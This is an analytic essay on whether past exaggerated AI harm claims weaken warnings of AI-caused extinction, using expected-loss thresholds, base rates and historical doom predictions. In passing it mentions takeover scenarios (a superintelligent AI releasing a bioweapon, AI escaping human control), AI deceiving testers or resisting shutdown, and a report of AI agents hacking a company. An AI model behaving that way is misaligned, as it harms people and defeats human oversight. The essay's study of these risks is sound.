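# Whether exaggerated claims about near-term AI harms undermine the case for catastrophic AI risk

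## The dispute and the terms it turns on

For years people have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) would cause various harms, and many of those harms have not occurred or have been smaller than predicted. Some of the same people also warn that AI could kill most of humanity. AI researchers, journalists, philosophers and scholars of technology disagree about whether the failed warnings about smaller harms are a reason to disbelieve this one.

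A near-term harm claim is a claim that AI is causing, or will cause within a few years, a specific harm such as job loss, election interference or cyberattacks. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an outcome that permanently disempowers humanity or kills a large share of it, with extinction as the extreme case.

The dispute has roughly three camps. Some hold that one sufficiently severe outcome justifies attention even if forecasters exaggerated nearly everything else. Others point to the long list of predicted disasters that never happened and see no reason to treat AI differently. A third group wants attention and money to go first to the harms AI already causes, however likely future harms may be.

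### The argument of September 2026

The dispute reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. On the social network X, he accused both firms of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Superintelligence is a still theoretical AI that is smarter than the most capable humans. Coxon's claim that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" spread widely. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views.

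Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed Coxon the next day. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was not an official Anthropic figure and that Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low. Coxon also told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both men were warning about systems that nobody has built yet, so the fact that people have survived the present ones does not contradict either warning.

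Hubinger's number was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists earlier estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that could include outcomes well short of extinction, so his figure is not quite comparable with the others.

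Many of the replies began by pointing out that such claims were familiar. An essay in Prospect objected that they "are nothing new", citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's regular prophecies. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compared the 10% with predictions from the 1920s onward that the next war would end civilisation. Some time before Coxon's post, the writer Casey Mock had said that the doomers' forecasts had been wrong "nearly without exception", which Marcus quoted with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*.

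### The argument in numbered steps

People who think that the catastrophic warning survives all this usually reason in the following way.

1. People have overstated most of the harms they predicted from AI.
2. At least one of the predicted outcomes would be extremely severe.
3. The probability of that outcome is not negligible.
4. So that outcome deserves attention.

Premise 1 doesn't contradict the rest, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and an overstated risk can still be real. If the evidence supports a 1% chance of extinction and someone claims 10%, the claim is ten times too high, but the evidence still supports 1%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, took this view of Coxon, writing that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but also that the account is plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers,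 With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reproduces the passage.

Premise 1 is a concession. The conclusion follows without it from the other two premises, given the further assumption that severe outcomes of non-negligible probability deserve attention. Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, since the outcome is everyone's death. The argument therefore depends on the probability in premise 3, which critics challenge. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* calls the rhetoric of AI leaders exaggerated "even if the underlying risks are real", but the risks it describes are crises that could kill people without ending civilisation. A reader who agrees with GZERO Media accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 3.

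Published estimates do little to settle the dispute. The Irish Times reports two from the work of the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 people, including "superforecasters" with better than average records of prediction, put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The events and dates differ, which explains some of the eightyfold gap but surely not all of it. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, and takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless". It is also unclear what people mean by such numbers. According to Axios, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, whereas outsiders understand it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft.

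"Not negligible" needs a cut-off too, and that depends on the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost.

Premise 1 is consistent with premise 3 but may still be evidence against it. A mechanic might wrongly tell a customer that the brakes, clutch and exhaust are faulty, and then say that the steering is about to fail. The earlier mistakes do not show that the steering is sound, but if the mechanic's word was the customer's only reason to worry, there is now less reason. If the customer can feel the wheel pulling to the left, the mechanic's record hardly matters. Similarly, how much the overstated claims about AI weaken the estimates of extinction depends on whether those estimates rest on the same people and methods, or on grounds that an outsider can examine separately.

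### Expected loss, base rate and reference class

Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the resulting loss. A cyclist who owns a £600 bicycle and faces a 5% chance of theft this year has an expected loss of £30. The cyclist will lose either £600 or nothing, but the £30 figure is a guide to how much a lock is worth. The same calculation explains why people who think extinction is very unlikely may still worry about it. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

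A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases judged similar. If the 7.40 train ran late on 12 of the last 60 mornings, its base rate of lateness is 20%. A passenger who knows nothing else about tomorrow should start by assuming a 20% chance that the train will be late.

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate, and choosing it is often the hard part. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old driver with a clean record could count accidents among all drivers, teenagers, or drivers with clean records. Each count gives a different rate, and the insurer cannot tell from the arithmetic which one to use.

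There is no settled reference class for AI. Mueller uses prophecies of civilisational ruin. GZERO Media uses panics over new technologies, including the printing press, radio and television, which few people expected to kill anyone. The world did not end in any of the cases in either class. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a similar list, from nuclear war to overpopulation, but grants that each prediction "has its own internal reasoning which should be evaluated apart from the broader trend".

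Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to numerical estimates of this risk mainly because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record (a set of scored past predictions, hits as well as misses) of forecasting one. He concludes that people at AI companies should warn without giving numbers. The objection is fair, but it applies to low estimates such as 0.1% as much as to high ones such as 10%.

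### Three ways exaggeration could do damage

First, exaggeration might count as evidence against catastrophic AI risk, lowering the probability that a reasonable person assigns to it. But anyone who counts missed forecasts against the people who warn about AI must also count them against the people who reassure. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at successive generations of language models since 2019, that the next would be much more capable, and of being wrong each time.

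Exaggeration might also make an audience stop listening, even if the evidence has not changed. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop answering the boy's cries, and the wolf comes anyway. An audience can also overreact. Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over doom forecasts raises risk because frightened people freeze, or hand power to undeserving people who promise safety.

Finally, exaggeration might send money, staff and political effort to the wrong place. This would carry an opportunity cost, the good that the same resources would have done elsewhere. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that regulators who build rules "around a future fantasy" give up on governing the technology that already exists. Marcus argues that people who proclaimed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most mental tasks) was imminent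 gave the AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they had to have the technology, and that a campaign for caution therefore sped up the race to build it.

These effects can occur separately. A government may ignore an accurate warning, or heed one and then spend badly. So a survey showing that the public had grown tired of AI warnings would not be evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

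### Five kinds of unfulfilled warning

"It hasn't come true" can describe a lie, an exaggerated claim, a false alarm, a warning whose date has not arrived, or a harm that people averted. Both critics and defenders of the AI warnings tend not to distinguish between these cases.

A lie is a statement the speaker does not believe. Hubinger's post immediately raised suspicions of lying. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

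A financial motive is unlikely in Coxon's case, however. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest. His departure does not establish what Hubinger's motives are, and sincere people can be mistaken.

An exaggerated claim gives a harm a higher probability, larger size or earlier date than the evidence available at the time supported. Such a claim may still come true by luck. A claim can also become exaggerated when others repeat it. Hubinger's 10% estimate was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. The Irish Times gave the date as 2030, and the summary above L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade". If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, 10% by 2036 would mean about 4% by 2030.

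A false alarm is a warning not followed by the event, and it need not have been a mistake. Mueller remarks sourly that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can claim to have been "90 percent right". He has a point, because survival would be only weak evidence against a 10% forecast. A reader who starts out thinking the chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% should, after ten years without extinction, still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of having been correct. Confident predictions are easier to discredit. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared a third world war inevitable, and each decade without one has counted heavily against his prediction.

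The deadlines in Coxon's warning ("end of the decade") and Hubinger's (ten years) have not yet passed, but the engineer Newport recalls gave himself months, which are now over.

The remaining case is a harm that people averted. The optimists in the L.A. Times cite the Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits, as a predicted doomsday that didn't happen because people fixed the problem. They offer this as grounds for calm, yet people made the repairs because they took the warning seriously. To tell an averted harm from a false alarm, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if nobody had acted, for instance by comparing repaired systems with similar ones left alone.

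## The case that one severe outcome is enough

People who defend warnings of AI catastrophe often point out that an unnecessary precaution wastes some money and effort, while failing to take a necessary one could kill everybody. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, sets out the argument in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, she writes, it is worth putting up with as many as ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one attack. At that limit, the villagers' hundred trips up the hill are together exactly as bad as the attack they prevent. With fewer false alarms, the villagers are better off responding every time.

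Grace objects that people now use "crying wolf" for openly voicing alarm about anything that turns out fine. She doesn't defend the boy in Aesop's fable, who was lying. She recalls people asking her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about one of OpenAI's earlier GPT models. She knew of nobody who had, and probably said so, but she now thinks she was wrong to rush to deny it, because she was conceding that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. Since warnings usually concern events that are still unlikely, most should turn out to be false alarms even if the warner is right about the risk.

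Grace admits that this could give an alarmist a permanent excuse. Her remedy is to collect and score track records, which could expose exaggeration. Suppose someone has given a hundred warnings about unrelated events, and none of the events has happened. If the warner put each probability at 1%, and those estimates were accurate, there was a 37% chance of this record, so it does not discredit the warner. If the warner put each at 10%, the chance was about 1 in 38,000, and the warner was almost certainly exaggerating. However, scoring requires a stated probability, and Coxon did not give one with the claim "could kill us all".

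### The action threshold

The ratio of ninety-nine to one holds only if responding to the alarm prevents the whole loss. Few precautions work that well, so a general rule must allow for partial protection. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss if disaster strikes an unprepared population, p the probability of the disaster, and e the share of L that the precaution prevents.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C for certain and still face an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. The precaution is worth its cost when

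C + (1 − e)pL < pL

which simplifies to C < epL, and therefore to

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. If the loss is a hundred times the cost of the precaution (L = 100C), the threshold depends on e as follows.

| Share of the loss prevented (e) | Action threshold | False alarms per real event, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 49 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9 |
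| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

If a precaution is half as effective for the same cost, disaster must be twice as likely to justify it. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the potential loss, and prevents only a hundredth of that loss, would break even only if disaster were certain.

Meteorologists have long used the version of this rule in which e = 1. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to the fable. If six villagers respond to an alarm and each loses an hour's work at $10 an hour, they lose $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, they lose $600. The threshold is 60/600, or 10%, so the boy should have called out whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was at least that high, even if up to 90% of his alarms were false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been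 to overestimate how rational the villagers were. However, the calculation treats the village as a single decision-maker, and the person who warns may not face the same losses as those who have to run.

The figures of 90% and 99% are upper limits, which apply if every warning comes at a probability right at the threshold. Some warnings will concern much likelier events. Roulston and Smith show that if forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the proportion of false alarms is half of one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, that is 49.5%, or roughly one false alarm for each real event. A group whose warnings almost never come true may therefore be following the rule correctly in a field where all the risks are small, or it may be overestimating the risks. An outsider can't tell which from the number of false alarms alone.

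### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse arrived at the same rule by asking why natural selection has left people with so much apparently needless panic, pain and vomiting. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If flight gives complete protection, fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%, and at that threshold 99 flights in every 100 are unnecessary. Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his calculations. The principle is named after household smoke detectors, which, as Johnson et al. (2013) explain, sometimes go off when someone burns the toast because a setting that avoided this might also miss a real fire.

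The biological version also allows for partial protection. Nesse (2004) states in *What's Your Law?* that a defence is worth using when its burden is smaller than the amount by which it reduces expected harm. This is the condition C < epL.

The biology supports the logic of Grace's argument but provides no evidence about AI. Animals inherit thresholds shaped by their ancestors' many encounters with predators, because fleeing too rarely or too often meant leaving fewer descendants. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. Even the numbers for animals are only illustrations, since Nesse could find no measurements of how well real defences distinguish danger from noise.

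Animals also revise their thresholds, as Nesse describes in his 2005 paper *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. If a cue repeatedly turns out to be harmless, an animal can safely respond to it less, while a series of narrow escapes is a reason to respond more. Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in this principle, because it does not settle which events were harmless cues and which were narrow escapes. A sceptic may regard each new model that did no great damage as another harmless cue. Someone more worried may see a narrow escape in the events of summer 2026, when, as the L.A. Times reported, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company.

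Nor does it always favour precaution. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although Nesse puts the chance that a fire engine will use a given hydrant on a given day at less than 1 in 100,000. The loss of parking seems small on any one day, but it accumulates, and Nesse suspects that it has far outweighed the value of easier access. He also suspects that towns would be safer if they put meters by the hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

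Nesse calls his principle a version of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. The lion and the hydrant involve ordinary, finite stakes, so the calculation can favor either taking a precaution or skipping it. Human extinction is so large a loss that almost any non-zero probability of it can seem to justify almost any precaution, which makes the argument much closer to Pascal's.

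### How much exaggeration the argument can absorb

For AI, the rule requires only that p be above the threshold, not that it be precise. Exaggeration therefore damages the argument only if the corrected probability falls below that level. If the threshold for some precaution is 1%, Hubinger's 10% could be ten times too high and still meet it. If the threshold is 0.1%, the estimate could be a hundred times too high. Defenders can therefore concede much about past exaggeration, but not everything. The estimate of 0.38% from the study of 89 forecasters would justify a precaution with a 0.1% threshold but not one with a 1% threshold.

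Some defenders state the argument without mentioning what precautions would cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped to found deep learning, the method behind current AI. Bengio said that extinction, or the destruction of democracies, would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". Under the rule, whether a probability is acceptable depends on how much the available precautions cost and how well they work. If nothing could reduce a 1% risk, no precaution would be worth paying for, and if a precaution were cheap and effective enough, a risk of 0.01% would justify it. Bengio evidently believes that useful precautions exist. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build AI that does not act on its own and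 can help to keep other systems safe. His 1% is best understood as a claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify work of this kind, which is plausible but depends on how well the work succeeds.

### Counting many possible harms

A related argument is that AI could cause so many kinds of disaster that one will surely happen, even if each is unlikely. AI might help someone make a pathogen, disable a power grid or start a war, or it might escape human control. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* makes a similar point about attacks: defenders may have to guard against a wide range of methods, while an attacker needs only one that works.

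The arithmetic is correct if the outcomes are independent. With twenty outcomes at 2% each, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one. But if either all twenty happen or none does, the chance of at least one is still 2%.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that all twenty outcomes require superintelligence, that there is a 10% chance of anyone building it, and that each outcome would then have an independent 20% chance. Each outcome still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 9.9%. Adding more such outcomes could never raise it above 10%, because none of them can happen without superintelligence.

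The extinction scenarios in published lists mostly depend on the same assumptions. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* ranks five and notes that most such scenarios involve a superintelligent AI. In one, the AI makes and releases a bioweapon; in another, it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* says the most extreme scenarios require both superintelligence and an AI that can design smarter successors without human help. Anyone who doubts those developments has a reason to doubt the whole list.

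Some dangers don't depend on superintelligence. Business Today mentions drones in warfare and cyberattacks on hospitals, and David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, told the L.A. Times that people are already handing over power to AI as it automates more of the economy. Including such dangers makes the items on the list more independent of one another and raises the chance that at least one will happen. But most attacks on hospitals would not come close to ending humanity. The higher figure is therefore the probability of some serious harm, and it would be a mistake to multiply it by the loss from extinction.

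Exaggeration can also affect every estimate on the list, and a long list offers little protection against that kind of error. If the same forecasters overestimated all twenty probabilities tenfold, correcting the error lowers each from 2% to 0.2%. The chance of at least one outcome then falls from 33% to 3.9%, even if the outcomes are fully independent.

Defenders have two good replies. First, even if the outcomes are dependent, the chance of catastrophe is at least that of the most likely single outcome, and 2% is already above a 1% threshold. This reply in effect gives up the appeal to many outcomes and returns to one severe outcome. Second, if many disasters have a common cause, one precaution directed at that cause could prevent all of them, which raises e and lowers the threshold.

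### The missing probability

Comparing the harm a disaster would do with the burden of preventing it lets people work out how probable the disaster must be before they should act, but not how probable it is. Someone who accepts every step of the derivation can still reject the conclusion about AI by putting the probability of disaster at one in a billion.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Gowers felt less concerned than Tsimerman and did not know the probability of extinction or how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. This is a reasonable response to an unknown probability, since studying the risk costs little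 and may show whether more expensive measures are justified.

Gowers adds that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. With more than eight billion people alive, that is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. But research cannot remove more risk than there is. If p is 10%, the mathematicians would have to eliminate a hundredth of the risk. If p is 0.38%, they would have to eliminate about a quarter of it, and if p is 0.1%, all of it. The figure of eight million therefore depends on an unstated assumption that p is at least 0.1%.

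Some critics treat the lack of a reliable probability as a reason not to worry. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because nobody can predict how AI will turn out, it will be fine. Alexander replies that complete uncertainty is not evidence of safety, and that people who had no idea when powerful AI would arrive sometimes found that the answer was "soon". A reader commenting on Grace's post calls a similar attitude a reversal of Pascal's Wager, in which people refuse to work on a possible catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% confident it will happen.

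Both objections are sound against anyone who demands near-certainty before acting. But they don't show that p is above any particular threshold, because uncertainty isn't evidence of danger either. The defender still needs positive reasons to think the catastrophe is likely enough to justify acting.

### From a study to a halt in development

"Deserves attention" could mean that a university should fund a study, or that every government should stop companies from training more capable models. The halt would cost far more, so it takes a higher probability of catastrophe to justify it. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A study costs 1 unit and would prevent 1% of the loss, while a halt costs 1,000 units and would prevent half of it. The study is worth funding if the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(0.01 × 10,000), or 1%. The halt is worthwhile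 only above 1,000/(0.5 × 10,000), or 20%. Someone who put the probability at 10% should therefore support the study and oppose the halt.

Public statements of the argument tend to move between calling for research and calling for a halt. When Bengio repeated his 1% remark to Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he concluded that researchers should explore several technical approaches at once, a fairly modest request. Other people use similar reasoning to demand a halt, but agreeing to the research does not mean agreeing to that.

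The least demanding option is not always the best one. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. Defenders of strong measures can also object that the example understates the size of the catastrophe. If extinction counts as a loss of a million units, the probability needed to justify the same halt falls from 20% to 0.2%. This objection has force, although multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses creates its own problems when budgets are limited.

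Governments can also choose something between a study and a halt. Nesse's rule for defences that vary in strength, such as fever, is to strengthen the response until a further increase would do more harm than it prevents. A government following that rule might, for instance, require outside testing of new models and then ask whether a pause would reduce the remaining risk enough to outweigh the harm it would cause.

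### Precautions with risks of their own

So far C has stood for ordinary losses, such as money or time, but some precautions can cause disasters. A fever helps the body fight infection, though above a certain temperature it can cause seizures, and Nesse points out that in such cases slightly too little of the defence is safer than slightly too much. A halt in AI development could go wrong in a similar way if it applied only to careful companies and let reckless ones take the lead. Marcus claims that something like this has already happened when he accuses campaigners for caution of speeding up the race.

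The threshold can include this danger. Let r be the added probability that the precaution itself causes a loss as large as L. The expected loss with the precaution is now C + (1 − e)pL + rL, and the precaution is worth taking when

p > (C/L + r)/e.

With L = 100C, e = 0.5 and r = 0.5%, the threshold rises from 2% to 3%. More importantly, it no longer falls towards zero as L grows. It stays above r/e, which is 1% here, because a larger loss increases the expected harm from the precaution in the same proportion as the expected harm it prevents. This is the most serious limit on the claim that severity is enough. Since the size of the loss does not help people decide whether to take a precaution that could itself cause a catastrophe, they have to compare the probabilities of catastrophe with and without it.

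A defender can answer that r varies greatly between precautions. Research into how models work is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a badly enforced halt, so the danger of one precaution may be a reason to choose another. Critics also need evidence for r, just as defenders need it for p. It would be inconsistent to dismiss extinction by AI as speculation and then rely on an equally speculative account of how regulation causes a catastrophe.

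Medicine gives reason not to assume that a defence is excessive just because it looks that way. Doctors have tried to calm apparently runaway immune responses in sepsis and severe viral infections. According to *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19*, the drugs have mostly been useless or harmful, except for corticosteroids in adults with severe COVID-19. This suggests that real overreactions may be less common than people suppose, though the paper accepts that some occur.

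## The case from base rates: past predictions of disaster that failed

To judge whether an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify precautions, sceptics often start from history. For about a century, educated people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, and it hasn't. If warnings about AI are another mistake of this kind, the starting estimate should be low, and the people raising the alarm have to explain why this case is different.

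### A century of predicted endings

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes this case in Palladium. He begins by dating popular belief in a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War. Earlier Christian movements expected Christ to transform the world, not machines to destroy it. The early Industrial Revolution produced no comparable fear. In the later nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed.

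In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Aircraft did flatten cities in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, when armies fought with pikes and muskets. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their pre-war populations within about a decade.

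In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of "cobalt bombs", whose fallout would stay lethal for years, and many people began to fear that a nuclear war would end all life. Nobody built such a bomb, and the weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the planet. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) described a collapse caused by pollution and exhausted resources. In the 1980s people feared a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block the sun. Later they feared that global warming would make the Earth uninhabitable. Landau-Taylor distinguishes this belief from scientists' forecasts of several degrees of warming.

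He thinks all these fears developed in much the same way. Intellectuals describe a process that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound, since enough warming would kill everyone. Some of them then publish a vivid scenario set a decade or two ahead, with looser assumptions and careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, and nobody announces that the disaster is no longer expected. He thinks the mistake is always to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

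This argument is better than a list of embarrassing quotations because it explains why people believe stories of doom. If a story would spread whether or not it was true, its popularity is no evidence for it. But this does not show that the story is false, since a real danger could attract the same scenarios and careless retellings. Landau-Taylor largely accepts this. He thinks technology may one day destroy civilisation and that its power to do so has grown since 1918.

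### How many of the predictions failed

The predictions on his list have had quite different fates.

| Prediction | What happened | A failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The next great war will end civilisation | The war came and civilisation survived | Yes |
| Mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s | The decade passed without the collapse | Yes |
| Industry will run out of metals and fuels | Both are more abundant than when people made the prediction | Yes, so far |
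| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Governments required industry to clean up | Unclear, because people acted |
| Nuclear war will end civilisation | Nobody has fought a large nuclear war | Untested |
| Warming will make the Earth uninhabitable | Some dates for flooded cities have passed, but warming continues | Too early to say |

Landau-Taylor credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving the pollution problem. Yet by his own account most wealthy countries mandated the improvements during the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Pollution and ozone damage look more like harms that people averted than like false alarms.

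Baldwin's prediction is the sceptic's best case. Statesmen tried to prevent the war, with the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, but it came anyway. Civilisation survived the war, so nobody can say that precautions saved it. Even so, the people who feared the bombing of cities were right that it would happen, though they exaggerated the harm it would do.

### Andreessen's demand for a test

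The investor Marc Andreessen made a related complaint in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a manifesto published by his firm, a16z. According to Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, he wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI. The manifesto traces the fear of our own inventions back to the Greek myth of Prometheus. Andreessen asks of those who expect AI to kill everyone, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complains that they usually answer that nobody can prove it won't happen.

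Andreessen has a point about warnings that come with no date or conditions. Landau-Taylor also notices that careful writers who speak only of possible scenarios are never publicly refuted. But nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction by waiting for it to happen, because nobody would be left to record the result. Researchers can test the intermediate claims, such as whether an AI system will deceive its testers or resist a shutdown. Andreessen also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. This is probably his most useful question, and people who warn about AI should have an answer.

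Sceptics often add that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary proof. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), a review of ways to estimate risks to humanity's existence, includes the similar principle that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other assertions. This is right as a rule about belief. Someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence about 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't to reach 1%, and about 10,000 times more likely to pass 50%. Acting takes less evidence, since even a 1% chance may justify a precaution.

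### The coffee comparison

In *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 recalls that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, once compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Kings and queens worried about coffee houses, but people now drink coffee without worry, and the comparison suggests they can be as relaxed about AI.

Scott Alexander, the critic of Cowen and Pinker, replies that people learn almost nothing from one groundless fear, because everyone already knew that some fears had been groundless. They need to know how often fears are groundless. Suppose that history contains a hundred warnings. Someone who goes looking for a false one will find it whether ninety of them were false or only ten, so finding it is not evidence for either possibility. But a warning drawn at random would be nine times as likely to be false in the first case as in the second. People tell the coffee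 story because the fear looks silly now, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

Alexander also notes that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, the opioid OxyContin and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War, and that many lost their lives or health as a result. A sceptic who relies on the rule that alarms are usually groundless must therefore show that groundless alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has counted them or could. His own examples are selected too, and none of those harms came close to ending humanity. They refute the idea that worrying is generally foolish, but they don't support predictions of extinction in particular.

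Alexander applies the same standard to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. Alexander once found this a helpful warning against overconfidence about superintelligence. But it is a single example, chosen because the expert turned out to be wrong. It works only against people who are absolutely certain that superintelligence is impossible, and hardly anyone holds that view.

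In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 argues that many of the mocked alarmists saw what was coming. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people value memorisation less, as Socrates had feared. The essay concedes that the alarmists got many details wrong and that the benefits were, on balance, worth the losses. These alarmists exaggerated real effects, as when the prospect of rebels meeting in coffee shops became "coffee shops will destroy society".

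One objection is that these examples are also selected. Opponents of gay marriage predicted that legal bestiality would follow, and opponents of the game Dungeons & Dragons predicted a spread of satanism, and both were wrong. Each side could keep producing such examples indefinitely. To settle the matter, someone would have to collect warnings by a rule that ignored how they turned out, then score them all. The essay's examples of fears that came true also concerned jobs and customs, and being right about textile workers doesn't make a person more believable about the end of the world.

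### Railways, electricity, the Large Hadron Collider and Y2K

There is little sign that anyone expected trains or electricity to end the world, though sceptics sometimes say people did. Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains might injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and some railway by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. The doctors were wrong, but they were predicting violence on trains. The fear of electricity was often reasonable. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on overhead wires in New York, in full view of the public, and residents demanded that the companies bury their cables. Counting either case as a failed prediction of extinction makes the record of such failures look longer than it is.

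The fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth came from laypeople. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, alleging that it would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. He cited a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine as his credentials. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, published a safety review, and leading physicists agreed that there was nothing to worry about. AI experts have given no such collective reassurance, and some of the most distinguished, including Hinton and Bengio, are among those warning of catastrophe. They may be wrong, but the collider case is poor evidence of how often experts are wrong about their own field.

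The Y2K bug was a real fault, and experts were worried about it. Popular accounts predicted that aircraft would fall from the sky and missiles would launch themselves. Programmers had been repairing systems for over a decade by the time the public took notice. Governments spent billions, and Russia and the United States cooperated to prevent a glitch in either country's early-warning system from starting a nuclear war.

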